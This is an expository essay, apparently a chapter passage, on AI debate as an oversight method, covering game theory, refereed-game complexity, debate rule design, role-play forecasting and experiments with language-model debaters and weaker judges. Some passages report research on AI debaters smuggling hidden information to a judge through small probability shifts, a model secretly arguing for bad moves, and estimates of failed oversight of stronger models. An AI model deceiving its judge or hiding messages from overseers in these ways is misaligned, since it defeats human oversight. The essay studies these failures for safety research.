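If the guard always watches door A, an intruder who knows this will take the loot behind door B, and the guard loses 1. If she always watches B, she loses 3. So if she sticks to one door, the smallest loss she can guarantee is 1.

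She can do better with a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with stated probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that she watches A. Her average loss is then

- 3(1 − *p*) if the intruder picks A, because she loses 3 whenever she is at B;
- *p* if the intruder picks B, because she loses 1 whenever she is at A.

Raising *p* reduces her loss at A and increases her loss at B. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, so 3(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 3/4. Her average loss is then 0.75, whichever door he picks. To follow this plan, she could draw a card from a shuffled pack each evening and watch B only if it is a spade.

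No other plan guarantees a smaller loss. Suppose the intruder picks A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. If the guard watches A, she loses 1 on three nights out of four. If she watches B, she loses 3 on one night out of four. Either way, she loses an average of 0.75 per night, and the same is true of any mixture of the two.

Game theorists call 0.75 the *value* of this game. Kovařík and Carey note that every two-player zero-sum game has a single value, which the players reach whenever neither could gain by changing strategy alone. In their model of debate, each debater can therefore treat the argument that follows a pair of answers as having one fixed value, provided both will argue as well as possible.

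### Refuting a worse plan by naming one door

Suppose Alice proposes watching each door half the time and claims that the guard will lose at most 0.75 on average. Bob plays the intruder and picks door A. The judge multiplies 3 by 1/2 and gets an average loss of 1.5, so the claim is false.

Bob doesn't know which door a real intruder would pick, but he doesn't need to, because Alice's worst-case claim covers both doors. If the claim fails for either door, Bob can refute it by naming that door, whether or not a real intruder would pick it. Debate can therefore settle a worst-case claim about a concealed choice, as long as the debaters know which choices are available and what each would lead to.

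Door A is the intruder's best response to this plan. Bob never needs to randomise against announced probabilities, because an average over several doors can't be higher than the result at the best of them. This would still be true with a thousand doors, and the judge would then rely on Bob to name the door where the plan does worst, as the Go novice relies on him to choose White's best reply.

A plan's *exploitability* is how much more it loses against a best response than the value of the game:

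| How often the guard watches A | Loss if he picks A | Loss if he picks B | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Three quarters of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Nine tenths of the time | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Always | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

To refute the half-and-half plan, Bob only has to show that it can lose more than 0.75. If Alice claims instead that no plan could do better than hers, the judge also needs to know the value of the game. Bob can help by proposing a better plan, which the judge checks in the same way.

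With many doors, a mixed strategy might need more probabilities than Alice could state. Ghosh and Watrous (2020), in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*, point to an earlier result by Althöfer and by Lipton and Young that reduces this problem. In games where each side makes one choice without seeing the other's, there is always a nearly optimal strategy of picking at random, with equal chances, from a fairly short list. The guard's list is A, A, A, B.

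### What goes wrong when secrecy fails

In Go, exactly one debater has a winning strategy, but that isn't true here if the debaters name doors in turn instead of announcing probabilities. When Alice names the guard's door first, Bob names the other one and the guard loses at least 1. When Bob goes first, Alice names the same door and the guard loses nothing. Kovařík and Carey also conclude that whoever goes second has an edge in their simplest model, where debaters take turns revealing facts about the world. In the guard's game, the edge disappears once the players announce probabilities, because the average loss is then 0.75 in either order.

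The judge must therefore control what Bob sees. Suppose Alice proposes the best plan, and Bob names a door after seeing the guard's card. Three quarters of the time, the guard is at A, Bob names B, and the guard loses 1. The rest of the time, the guard is at B, Bob names A, and the guard loses 3. The guard's average loss is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, twice what Alice claimed. Bob seems to have refuted Alice, but her claim was correct for an intruder who can't see the card.

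If the real intruder can watch the guard through a window, Bob's version is accurate. The guard's average loss is then *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*, which is smallest when *p* is 1. She should always watch A and accept a loss of 1, because randomising would only give the intruder an occasional chance at the more valuable loot. The judge can't decide which plan is better without knowing whether there is a window, and role-playing the intruder won't reveal that.

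Alice can also benefit from a leak. If she hears Bob's door before choosing the guard's, and then claims she chose at random, she can match him every time, so even the half-and-half plan will seem to lose nothing. The judge can prevent both kinds of cheating by drawing the card after Alice has announced her probabilities and Bob has named his door.

Two suggestions in the 2018 debate proposal could reveal the concealed choice to Bob. Irving and colleagues mention that a debate about a random process could fix the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, which would tell Bob where the guard will be. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output, because this would make deliberate lies easy to discover. But if Alice has already drawn the card, Bob could find it in her activations.

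They also suggest having both debaters make their statements at the same time, to remove any advantage from speaking first or last. This suggestion suits the guard better, but they warn that it may make debates noisier or harder to learn, partly because good play may then require mixed strategies.

### What one night can show

A novice can see who won a finished game of Go, but a judge learns much less from a single night, because the guard's loss that night is 0, 1 or 3, never the average of 0.75.

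If the judge plays one round and Bob picks A, a guard following the best plan has a one-in-four chance of being at B and losing 3, which would make a true claim look false. With the half-and-half plan, there is an even chance that she is at A and loses nothing, so a false claim would look true.

Many rounds would help. If Bob picks A on 40 nights, he should find it unwatched about 10 times under the best plan and about 20 times under the half-and-half plan. A judge who suspects the half-and-half plan whenever Bob finds A unwatched at least 15 times will be wrong about 5% of the time if the guard is following the best plan, and about 4% of the time if she is following the half-and-half plan. If the judge compares the announced probabilities instead, he needs only one multiplication and makes no errors.

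Announced probabilities are useful only if the guard follows them. The judge can count the spades in the guard's pack, but may need those 40 nights to find out whether she follows the cards.

A debater can easily mislead the judge by choosing which night to describe. Alice can describe a night when the guard lost nothing, and Bob one when she lost 3, and both may be accurate. Irving and colleagues consider answering a misleading sample with an equally plausible one that supports the opposite conclusion. This can show the judge that one sample doesn't settle the matter, but they note that a dishonest debater could use the same method to discredit a reasonable sample.

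### Judges who question the debaters separately

Secrecy can also help the judge. Theorists study this in *refereed games*. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) defines these as conversations between a referee with limited computing power and two players with unlimited computing power. One player wants the referee to answer yes and the other wants it to answer no. Neither player sees the messages between the referee and the other player.

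In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, both debaters see everything, and the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. What the referee can decide when the players' messages are hidden depends on how the conversation runs:

| How the game runs | What each player sees | Problems the referee can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The players take many turns | Every message | PSPACE |
| Each player sends one message, and the referee asks nothing | Only that player's own message | S₂ᵖ |
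| The referee asks each player one question, and each replies | Only that player's own messages | PSPACE |
| The referee and players exchange many rounds of questions and replies | Only that player's own messages | EXP |

EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. It contains all of PSPACE and is probably larger, though nobody has proved that it is larger. So a referee who can question the players privately for many rounds can probably decide more problems than the judge of an open debate. A detective who questions two suspects in separate rooms has a similar advantage, because neither suspect can adjust their story to fit the other's.

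Two results together establish the EXP entry. Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that computes a player's best guaranteed strategy in time polynomial in the size of the *game tree*, the diagram of every way the game could go. The algorithm requires the players to remember everything they have done and seen. The tree of a game with polynomially many moves is at most exponentially large, so exponential time is enough to decide who should win. Feige and Kilian later proved the converse, that a game of this kind exists for every problem in EXP. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, also credits them with the PSPACE result for one question and one reply.

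The guard and the intruder each send one message, and the referee asks no questions. A referee in this kind of game can probably decide less than one in an open debate. Ghosh and Watrous explain that S₂ᵖ, the class of problems such games can decide, lies within the class that a fast randomised algorithm could solve without error if it could get instant answers to questions in NP.

Even S₂ᵖ doesn't quite fit the guard's problem. It covers questions for which the player on the correct side has a message that wins whatever the other player sends. Neither the guard nor the intruder has such a message, since every door loses to some choice the opponent could make.

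Feigenbaum also distinguishes two standards for winning. Under the approximate standard, the correct side must be able to win at least two thirds of the time. Under the exact standard, the referee must distinguish a game whose value is just below one half from one whose value is one half or more. Checking Alice's claim that the guard loses 0.75, rather than 0.76, requires this kind of precision. When the players' messages are hidden, the two standards may define different classes of problems, depending on the number of rounds.

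Results for open debates are much less sensitive to such details. Feigenbaum reports that these debates still give PSPACE if the referee reads only a few bits of the transcript, or if one player only tosses coins. No form of hidden-information game corresponds as reliably to a single class. Even the number of messages matters, and *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists the power of games with any fixed number of turns from three upwards as an open question. Papers also count turns differently. Feige and Kilian's "one-round" game, with a question and a reply, has two turns by Ghosh and Watrous's count.

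If the player arguing for yes may forget earlier rounds while the other remembers them, the referee can decide every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Barnes and Christiano used a similar weakness in the iceberg debates by letting a debater question an opponent's teammate who had missed the later statements.

All these theorems assume that the question contains everything needed to answer it. The guard's table of losses meets this condition for a worst-case claim, but it contains no information about a particular intruder's habits.

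### "This intruder prefers B"

Suppose Alice now proposes watching B every night and says this intruder prefers B. Her claim about the intruder is a behavioural prediction. If he picks B with probability *b*, watching B loses 3(1 − *b*) on average. That is less than the guaranteed 0.75 only if *b* is more than 3/4.

Alice's statement could therefore be true and her plan still bad, because "prefers B" is true whether he picks B 60% or 90% of the time. At 60%, watching B loses 1.2 on average, while watching A loses only 0.6. At 90%, watching B loses 0.3 on average, which is an improvement on 0.75.

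An intruder who prefers B is not necessarily careless. The strategy that guarantees him 0.75 picks B three quarters of the time, because the guard is usually at A. The guard gains by always watching B only if the intruder picks it more than three quarters of the time.

The prediction also has to be quite reliable. Suppose Alice says the intruder picks B 90% of the time, and if she is wrong, he always picks A. The guard should watch B every night only if the chance that Alice is right exceeds five in six. If Alice is wrong, the guard loses 3, four times her guaranteed loss.

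Bob can still role-play the intruder, but he will name A because that wins him the debate, just as he would play a manager who refuses every raise. The resulting loss of 3 shows that always watching B does badly in the worst case, but is not evidence about this intruder. No other move in the game would reveal *b* either.

The judge is in the same position with the coin that nobody ever reveals. Irving and colleagues mention this coin while discussing questions too large to show a judge, such as one about an image with ten billion pixels. The debaters would reveal small parts of the image, which works only if they can't fake those parts, but with the coin they have nothing to show.

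An intruder's habits, unlike a single hidden toss, may be on record from earlier break-ins. If the debaters can quote a police log, they have evidence to argue about. The log won't show which door he will pick tonight, but it can help the judge estimate *b*.

### Debaters who know different things

Whether both debaters have read the log also matters. Kovařík and Carey's main model, in which both debaters know everything, fits this case poorly. In one of their illustrative questions, "Will person A beat person B in a poker game?", both debaters would already know who wins. Their suggested extension to debaters with partial knowledge would fit the intruder case better, with Alice reading some pages of the log and Bob reading others.

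They also distinguish a debate that gives the right answer in every possible world from one that is accurate on average. The second standard is more realistic when the debaters have only a log, because even an honest log can contain an unusual run of break-ins.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, calculate how much a judge can learn from debaters with different amounts of evidence. The judge publishes a rule for choosing the winner. Each debater then presents one argument without seeing the other's, and the judge can check that both are genuine. The side that deserves to win usually has more arguments to choose from, so a good rule favors the debater with more choice.

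In one example, two economists argue about whether raising the minimum wage has helped productivity. Of 40 past increases, either 32 support one economist and 8 the other, or the reverse. Each economist must submit four supporting examples. The judge can't tell who is right from these alone, because both economists have at least four. But the economist with 32 examples can choose four in 35,960 ways, while the other has only 70 ways. Even an arbitrary rule, such as favouring countries with seven-letter names, would help the economist with more examples.

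The same numbers fit a log of 40 break-ins, 32 at door B and 8 at door A, if Alice must submit four of the break-ins at B and Bob must submit four of those at A. The best kind of rule depends on what the debaters know about each other's evidence.

Both debaters know the whole log. The judge highlights about one in every 222 possible sets of four at random, separately for each debater. A highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one. For each pair of highlighted sets, the judge tosses a coin in advance to decide which would win. Alice will have about 162 highlighted sets, while Bob will usually have none. If he has one or two, she can almost certainly find a set of her own that beats them. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this type picks the wrong side at most 0.0035% of the time.

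**Each debater knows only their own evidence.** Alice can no longer look for a set that beats Bob's, because she doesn't know which sets he has. The judge instead ranks all the possible sets in random order, and the debater who submits the higher-ranked set wins, so each debater does best by submitting their own highest-ranked set. Bob wins if the highest-ranked of the 36,030 available sets is one of his 70, which happens about 0.2% of the time. This error is still small, but it is more than fifty times the limit when both debaters know the whole log.

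The difference grows with the amount of evidence. Let *r* be the ratio of the arguments available to the right side to those available to the wrong side. If the debaters know each other's options, the smallest possible error falls faster than one over any polynomial in *r*. If they don't, Heckett and Conitzer guarantee only that the error falls in proportion to 1/*r*, and they prove that no better guarantee is possible in general.

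Private information can even make extra arguments harmful. Suppose the debaters play rock-paper-scissors with cards, and the debater who deserves to win always receives the one card that beats the opponent's. Under the usual rules, that debater always wins. But if that debater receives all three cards and can't see the opponent's, they no longer know which card to play, and no rule can remove the error completely. If both debaters knew the cards, the extra ones could do no harm.

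Heckett and Conitzer also prove that some problems require the kind of randomness the guard uses. Under the best rule, the winner may be random for certain pairs of arguments, or the debaters may have a reason to choose their arguments at random.

These results help with the intruder only if the judge asks the right question. The judge can use the rules to identify the door the intruder has picked more often, but the guard needs to know whether the intruder picks B more than three quarters of the time. Suppose the log contains 28 break-ins at B and 12 at A. If the intruder keeps to that habit, the guard will lose 0.9 on average by watching B, which is worse than the guaranteed 0.75. Yet Alice has 20,475 sets of four to choose from and Bob only 495, so she wins about 98% of the time under the random ranking. If the judge then approves her plan to watch B, the guard will be at the wrong door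 even though the debate correctly established that the intruder prefers B.

If there is no log, neither debater has a verifiable argument. In Heckett and Conitzer's model, both then make a default move, which amounts to doing nothing. They do this whichever side is right, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart. If each side is equally likely to be right, any rule the judge chooses will be wrong half the time.

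## Predicting real adversaries by acting out their part or arguing about them

If the guard bets on the intruder's habits, her plan depends on how likely the intruder is to follow them. A judge can check that probability by watching the intruder make the same choice many times, but most people who plan against an opponent see only one response. The judge then has to rely on someone's prediction, and some ways of predicting opponents are much more accurate than others.

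### Checking a probability with fresh samples

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how a debate can settle a disputed probability. They call their 2023 protocols *doubly-efficient debate* because both the honest debater and the judge need to do only a limited amount of work. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, a debater named Alice has to say whether a study has a clear flaw. Reasonable people may disagree, so she gives a probability, such as a 75% chance that a randomly chosen person would call the study flawed.

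The debate runs as follows:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part, and the answer counts as yes if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. As long as Bob's number is random, Alice can't choose the randomness herself.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
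4. The judge then draws fresh samples of the disputed answer, for example by asking new people about the study. Bob wins if the share who say yes is too far from Alice's figure.

If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the result of the last step. Whichever debater is honest wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the other does, and repeating the debate makes the majority verdict more reliable.

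The number of samples the judge draws is

*r* = 192*d*² log 100, where *d* = 150*K*.

*K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors, much as ρ did for the lease. If every probability along the way is wrong by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*ε.

For a fairly robust calculation with *K* = 1, *d* is 150, *d*² is 22,500, and *r* is 4,320,000 × log 100, which is about 19.9 million samples with natural logarithms. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with base-two logarithms, which would give 28.7 million. If *K* is 10, the judge needs a hundred times as many samples.

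Those numbers are so large because the judge rules against Alice if her probability differs from the sample by 1/(4*d*) or more, which is one part in 600 when *K* is 1. A judge who only needed to know a share to within three percentage points would usually need only about a thousand samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked their theorem in Lean with different constants, which they recommend trusting if in doubt, so 20 million is a rough figure. The number doesn't grow with the length of the calculation if *K* stays the same.

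Holland and colleagues show that even within this tolerance, Alice can shift many of her probabilities slightly, still win, and use the shifts to pass the judge information unrelated to the question.

A shop can use sampling to learn what share of its customers would accept a higher price, because it can try the price on a few thousand of them. The employee who wants a raise can't sample her manager this way, because the protocol needs independent answers and any later answer from her manager would depend on the first. She could ask about other managers, but she would learn only how managers in general respond, so she needs a good stand-in to predict her own.

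### Acting out real conflicts

In the late 1990s, the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator. Contact Energy, one of the resulting companies, wanted to know how its competitors would behave, so its executives played the rival managers in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they had expected something very different. A Contact manager later said the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost."

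Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story before testing whether acting out a conflict really does predict how it will end. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, built on earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. They took real conflicts, disguised most of them, and gave participants a description and a list of decisions that might have resulted. Green compared three ways of choosing from the list:

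- **Unaided judgement.** Participants, mostly students, read the description and chose the decision they thought most likely.
- **Game theory.** Green emailed the material to 558 game theorists, and 21 made predictions using whatever methods they liked.
- **Role-playing in groups.** Each participant read one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. The participants then met in character and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted the group's decision as its forecast.

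In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, each group had two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. They wore name badges and could hold private discussions. If they hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Most groups took between 45 minutes and an hour.

Across six conflicts, unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, game theorists 37%, and the groups 64%. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one of the six and added three new ones. The table shows how often each method predicted the actual decision:

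| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Groups acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company tries to take over a rival | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
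| Managers disagree about investing in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

The groups did best in every conflict, though some of these percentages rest on few forecasts. For example, only ten groups acted out the takeover, and only seven game theorists made forecasts about it. The groups' most common decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

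More experience and time didn't seem to help the game theorists. Those with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and the rest 29%. Forecasts that took less than 40 minutes were slightly more accurate than those that took longer. This is discouraging for a judge who hopes longer arguments will produce better predictions.

Most judges also wouldn't know whom to trust. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, students and conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for groups of novices acting out the conflict, and 30% for novices using their own judgement. In a debate, they might well have believed a game theorist over someone who reported what the role-playing groups did.

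### Objections to the experiments

In published comments on the first paper, Erev and colleagues and Goodwin suggested that some conflicts might suit game theorists better than others. Green therefore chose the three new conflicts to resemble ones that game theorists had tried to predict in their own research. The objection had some merit. The game theorists averaged 39% on these conflicts, up from 26% on the earlier five, but the groups still averaged 63%.

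The conflict that Green dropped concerned a drug company deciding what to do about a dangerous product. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) left it out because the consumers on the other side had no part in the role-play, so there was no interaction to simulate. This distinction is reasonable, but it made game theory look worse in the comparison by lowering the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%. That drop implies that they had been right about the drug company roughly 80% of the time, so they may be much better at predicting one side's decision than the outcome of a negotiation.

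Armstrong argued that the remaining biases in the design favoured the game theorists, and that the real advantage of role-playing was probably larger. However, he had developed the method and supplied much of the data. Green replied to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion. In 2005 Green could find no comparable research apart from his own and Armstrong's, so the results lacked independent replication.

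Green acknowledges several other limits. Eight conflicts are a small sample, and nobody can show that they are typical. He has no evidence that the game theorists built formal models, so the experiments tested the forecasts of people who know game theory rather than the theory itself. The outcomes could also be hard to classify. When five people compared the listed options with what had happened, most thought that no option fully matched the outcome in three of the eight conflicts.

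For six conflicts, the researchers also wrote the list of options after the conflict had ended. Real planners don't have such a list. If the employee hasn't thought that her manager might offer extra holiday instead of money, she can't give that offer a probability. The experiments measured how well people choose among known responses, but not how well they find responses that nobody has considered.

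### What a lone debater resembles

In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong used nine conflicts to test the common advice to predict opponents by putting yourself in their shoes. They asked participants to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. Students were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers treated as experts, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have given 28%. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

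If Bob tells the judge what the manager would say, he is in much the same position as these role-thinkers. He considers her budget and temper and imagines her reply, but nobody responds to him. In a group role-play, the person playing the employee might mention a rival job offer, and the person playing the manager would have to respond immediately. The experiment doesn't show whether this exchange produced the extra accuracy or whether having several people involved would have been enough.

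The debaters could get closer to the group method by acting out the meeting, with Alice as the employee and Bob as the manager. But Bob would still gain by refusing every raise, whereas nobody paid the students more for reaching one decision than another.

The water dispute shows how much this could matter. In 1975, Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow to Iraq, and both countries moved troops to their border. Saudi Arabia called them to talks. If Alice claims that the talks will prevent a war, Bob's best move as Iraq is to bomb the dam. Syria actually released more water, as nine out of ten groups of students acting out the dispute had decided it would. A peaceful settlement was good for Iraq, so the students playing Iraq could accept one, but Bob would lose the debate by accepting it.

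Being assigned a side can also distort people's predictions without anyone lying. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which participants played a lawyer for one side before reading about a legal dispute. Both sides read the same material, but each side's estimate of a fair judgment leaned in its own favour. Two debaters could sincerely disagree about the manager for the same reason, and the judge might not find the truth halfway between their predictions.

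One remedy is to separate the actors from the debaters. Some copies of a model could play the manager and the employee, instructed to pursue those people's aims, while Alice and Bob argue about whether the simulations were realistic. The judge could then run many simulations and count the outcomes. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends that role-players be somewhat similar to the people they represent, which would give the debaters something concrete to argue about. Green's results suggest that a rough match may be enough. In the dispute over new plants, he gave the leading roles in eight groups to students who identified themselves as natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of these groups predicted the decision correctly, as did five of the nine others.

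With AI models, the judge could run a large number of simulations, perhaps even the millions that the sampling formula requires. But these would sample the models' behaviour, and only the real manager's behaviour matters. In one of the eight conflicts, the groups' most common decision was wrong, so more groups of the same kind would probably have made a judge more confident in the mistake.

### Language models as adversaries

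Simulations are useful only if the models behave like the people they represent, and studies that compare the two have found important differences. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how national security experts and language models played the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in particular actions and strategic tendencies. Results also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it chose the team's actions directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. The simulated players in those discussions agreed with one another far too readily.

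Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour. If the employee tells a model that her manager is cautious and hates confrontation, the reply it predicts should reflect those traits. If it doesn't, the model can at best simulate an average manager.

Results from negotiation are similar. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon et al., 2025) compared how people and models with matching personality profiles handled a dispute. One model came closest to people in its language and displays of anger, and another in its strategy, but large gaps remained. A debater could therefore win a judge's trust with a simulated manager who talks like the real one but bargains differently.

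In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed, but they often used nuclear weapons and never chose to give way, even when they were losing. No human leaders played the same games, so the results don't directly measure how the models differ from human leaders. Payne considers such simulations valuable if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour. Without that calibration, a judge can't tell whether a simulated refusal reflects how the real opponent would act or just a habit of the model.

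### Team B and Soviet intentions

The United States government tried something like a debate about a real adversary in 1976. Each year, the CIA and other agencies produced a secret estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Critics, including members of the president's intelligence advisory board, believed these estimates understated the threat. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let outside experts examine the same evidence and write competing reports.

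Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions about Soviet missile accuracy and Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, chaired by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, dealt with what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. People usually mean this third panel when they say "Team B". The government's analysts were "Team A".

Team B accused the analysts of counting weapons while assuming Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. Team B was predicting behaviour, but it based some of its argument on what the Soviet Union might be able to do.

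The two teams confronted each other that November and then presented their cases to the advisory board, which had pressed for the exercise, but no one was assigned to pick a winner. The agencies wrote the final estimate themselves. It was more pessimistic than earlier ones, though people involved disagreed about how much Team B had influenced it. The dispute soon leaked to newspapers, whose readers couldn't examine the secret evidence.

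Later evidence contradicted several of Team B's claims about weapons. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as it had. The team also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might already be in service undetected. Team A could hardly refute this, just as Zane couldn't refute the vague warning about a trapped queen.

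The analysts' record was also mixed. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown more slowly since the mid-1970s than the agency had estimated. Intentions are harder to establish than the number of bombers. Pipes continued to defend Team B's account of Soviet military thinking. Soviet planners did prepare to fight a nuclear war, but that doesn't show they intended to start one.

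The organisers had deliberately chosen members for Team B who were more pessimistic about the Soviet Union than the CIA was, and the Senate's intelligence committee later criticised the panel for representing only one segment of expert opinion. No outside panel argued that the estimates were too pessimistic, so the advisory board heard a forceful case for moving the estimate in only one direction. A third team with the same evidence and a reason to look for exaggeration might have challenged the figure of 500 bombers years before anyone could count the actual bombers.

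## Experiments on AI debate when the judge can check little

In 1976, the president's advisory board could not check what Soviet leaders intended, so it had to rely on the arguments. AI researchers have since deliberately put judges in a similar position, with language models as the debaters. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how often the judges reach them.

Searches in October 2026 found no experiment in which language models debate game moves, negotiation or strategic advice before a weaker judge. The chess trials with human advisors remain the closest match. Other experiments are less directly relevant to hidden responses, and how much they show depends on what the judge could check and what kind of claim was disputed.

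### Language models arguing over moves

The closest experiment on choosing moves had no judge. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four copies of a language model played chess as a team against an engine. On each turn, they discussed a list of candidate moves and then voted. In the median game, a single copy alone finished level with the engine, while the team finished about two pawns ahead. When one of the four secretly argued for weak moves, using the most damaging lies the researchers could develop, the team finished nearly three pawns behind. It still chose the best move on the list 61.5% of the time, down from 69.1%, so a few extra bad moves were probably enough to lose the advantage.

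These disputes concern an opponent's replies, since the value of a chess move depends on how the opponent can answer it. But all the voters could see the board and were as strong as the liar, so the result is little evidence of how a weaker judge would do.

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) includes a judge and has models compare one another's solutions to chess puzzles. But in every puzzle the right move gives immediate checkmate, so there is no opponent's reply to predict.

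In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared several contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, including Debate, Mafia (a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest) and Wargames (a simulated military conflict). They considered a chain of oversight in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. For a total gap of 400 rating points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia and 9.4% in Wargames. Elasky and colleagues note that oversight succeeds less often in every contest as the overseen system gets stronger.

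These figures don't show that debate is the best way to deal with a scheming opponent. Only the first contest is a debate, so the figures compare different tasks, and Mafia and Wargames may be harder for the weaker side. Neither game has debaters argue before a judge about an opponent's next move.

### Stories that the judge could not read

Most early experiments used reading comprehension questions about a story that only the debaters had read. Debates of one or two turns didn't help the judge significantly. Michael and colleagues then got good results with skilled human debaters but, according to a 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues, not with GPT-4.

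Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, succeeded with language models. The judge could check that a quotation really came from the story but couldn't read the rest. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer when the most persuasive models were arguing:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
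| Weaker language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, but making consultants more persuasive reduced it. This fits the original argument for debate, since a persuasive liar does less harm when an equally persuasive opponent can answer.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, as long as the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate clearly beat the judge working alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed.

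Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge evidence they don't have. None of the questions were about how an opponent would respond to a proposed action. If a rival has concealed a bid from everyone, neither debater has a passage to quote, so the main reason for the 88% result no longer applies.

### A few questions can be worse than none

In a 2026 experiment with fictional worlds, judges did worse with a little access to the evidence than with none. The experiment used page-long descriptions of three invented continents, written by a language model, with 106 questions about them. Two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

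The judge hadn't read the description, but could put a limited number of assertions to another model that had. That model replied "yes" if the text supported the assertion, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Judge | No questions | One | Two | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
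| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge was wrong in 6 of 318 debates when it could ask nothing and in 30 of 318 when it could ask two questions. It made no errors in the 39 debates that allowed twenty questions. Twenty questions therefore seem to have been enough to undo the increase in errors, though a judge with a true error rate of 7% could still make no errors in 39 debates.

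The author looked at debates that the judge got right without questions but wrong with them, and found two main causes. One was a misleading "no" in reply to the judge's question. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The judge received a "no" instead and lost faith in the honest debater. This kind of mistake accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

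About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors came from a different mistake. The judge checked a claim by the dishonest debater, found that it was true, and ruled for that debater even though the claim didn't support the answer.

Better replies would prevent the first mistake but not the second. Suppose the judge in the lease dispute uses her only question to ask a lawyer whether clause 19 requires notice in writing. The lawyer says yes, as Alice claimed. But clause 19 would require written notice whether or not the tenant had a loophole, so the answer shouldn't change the judge's mind. The employee could make the same mistake by confirming that her company has money for raises, which is also true of many companies whose managers refuse to give them.

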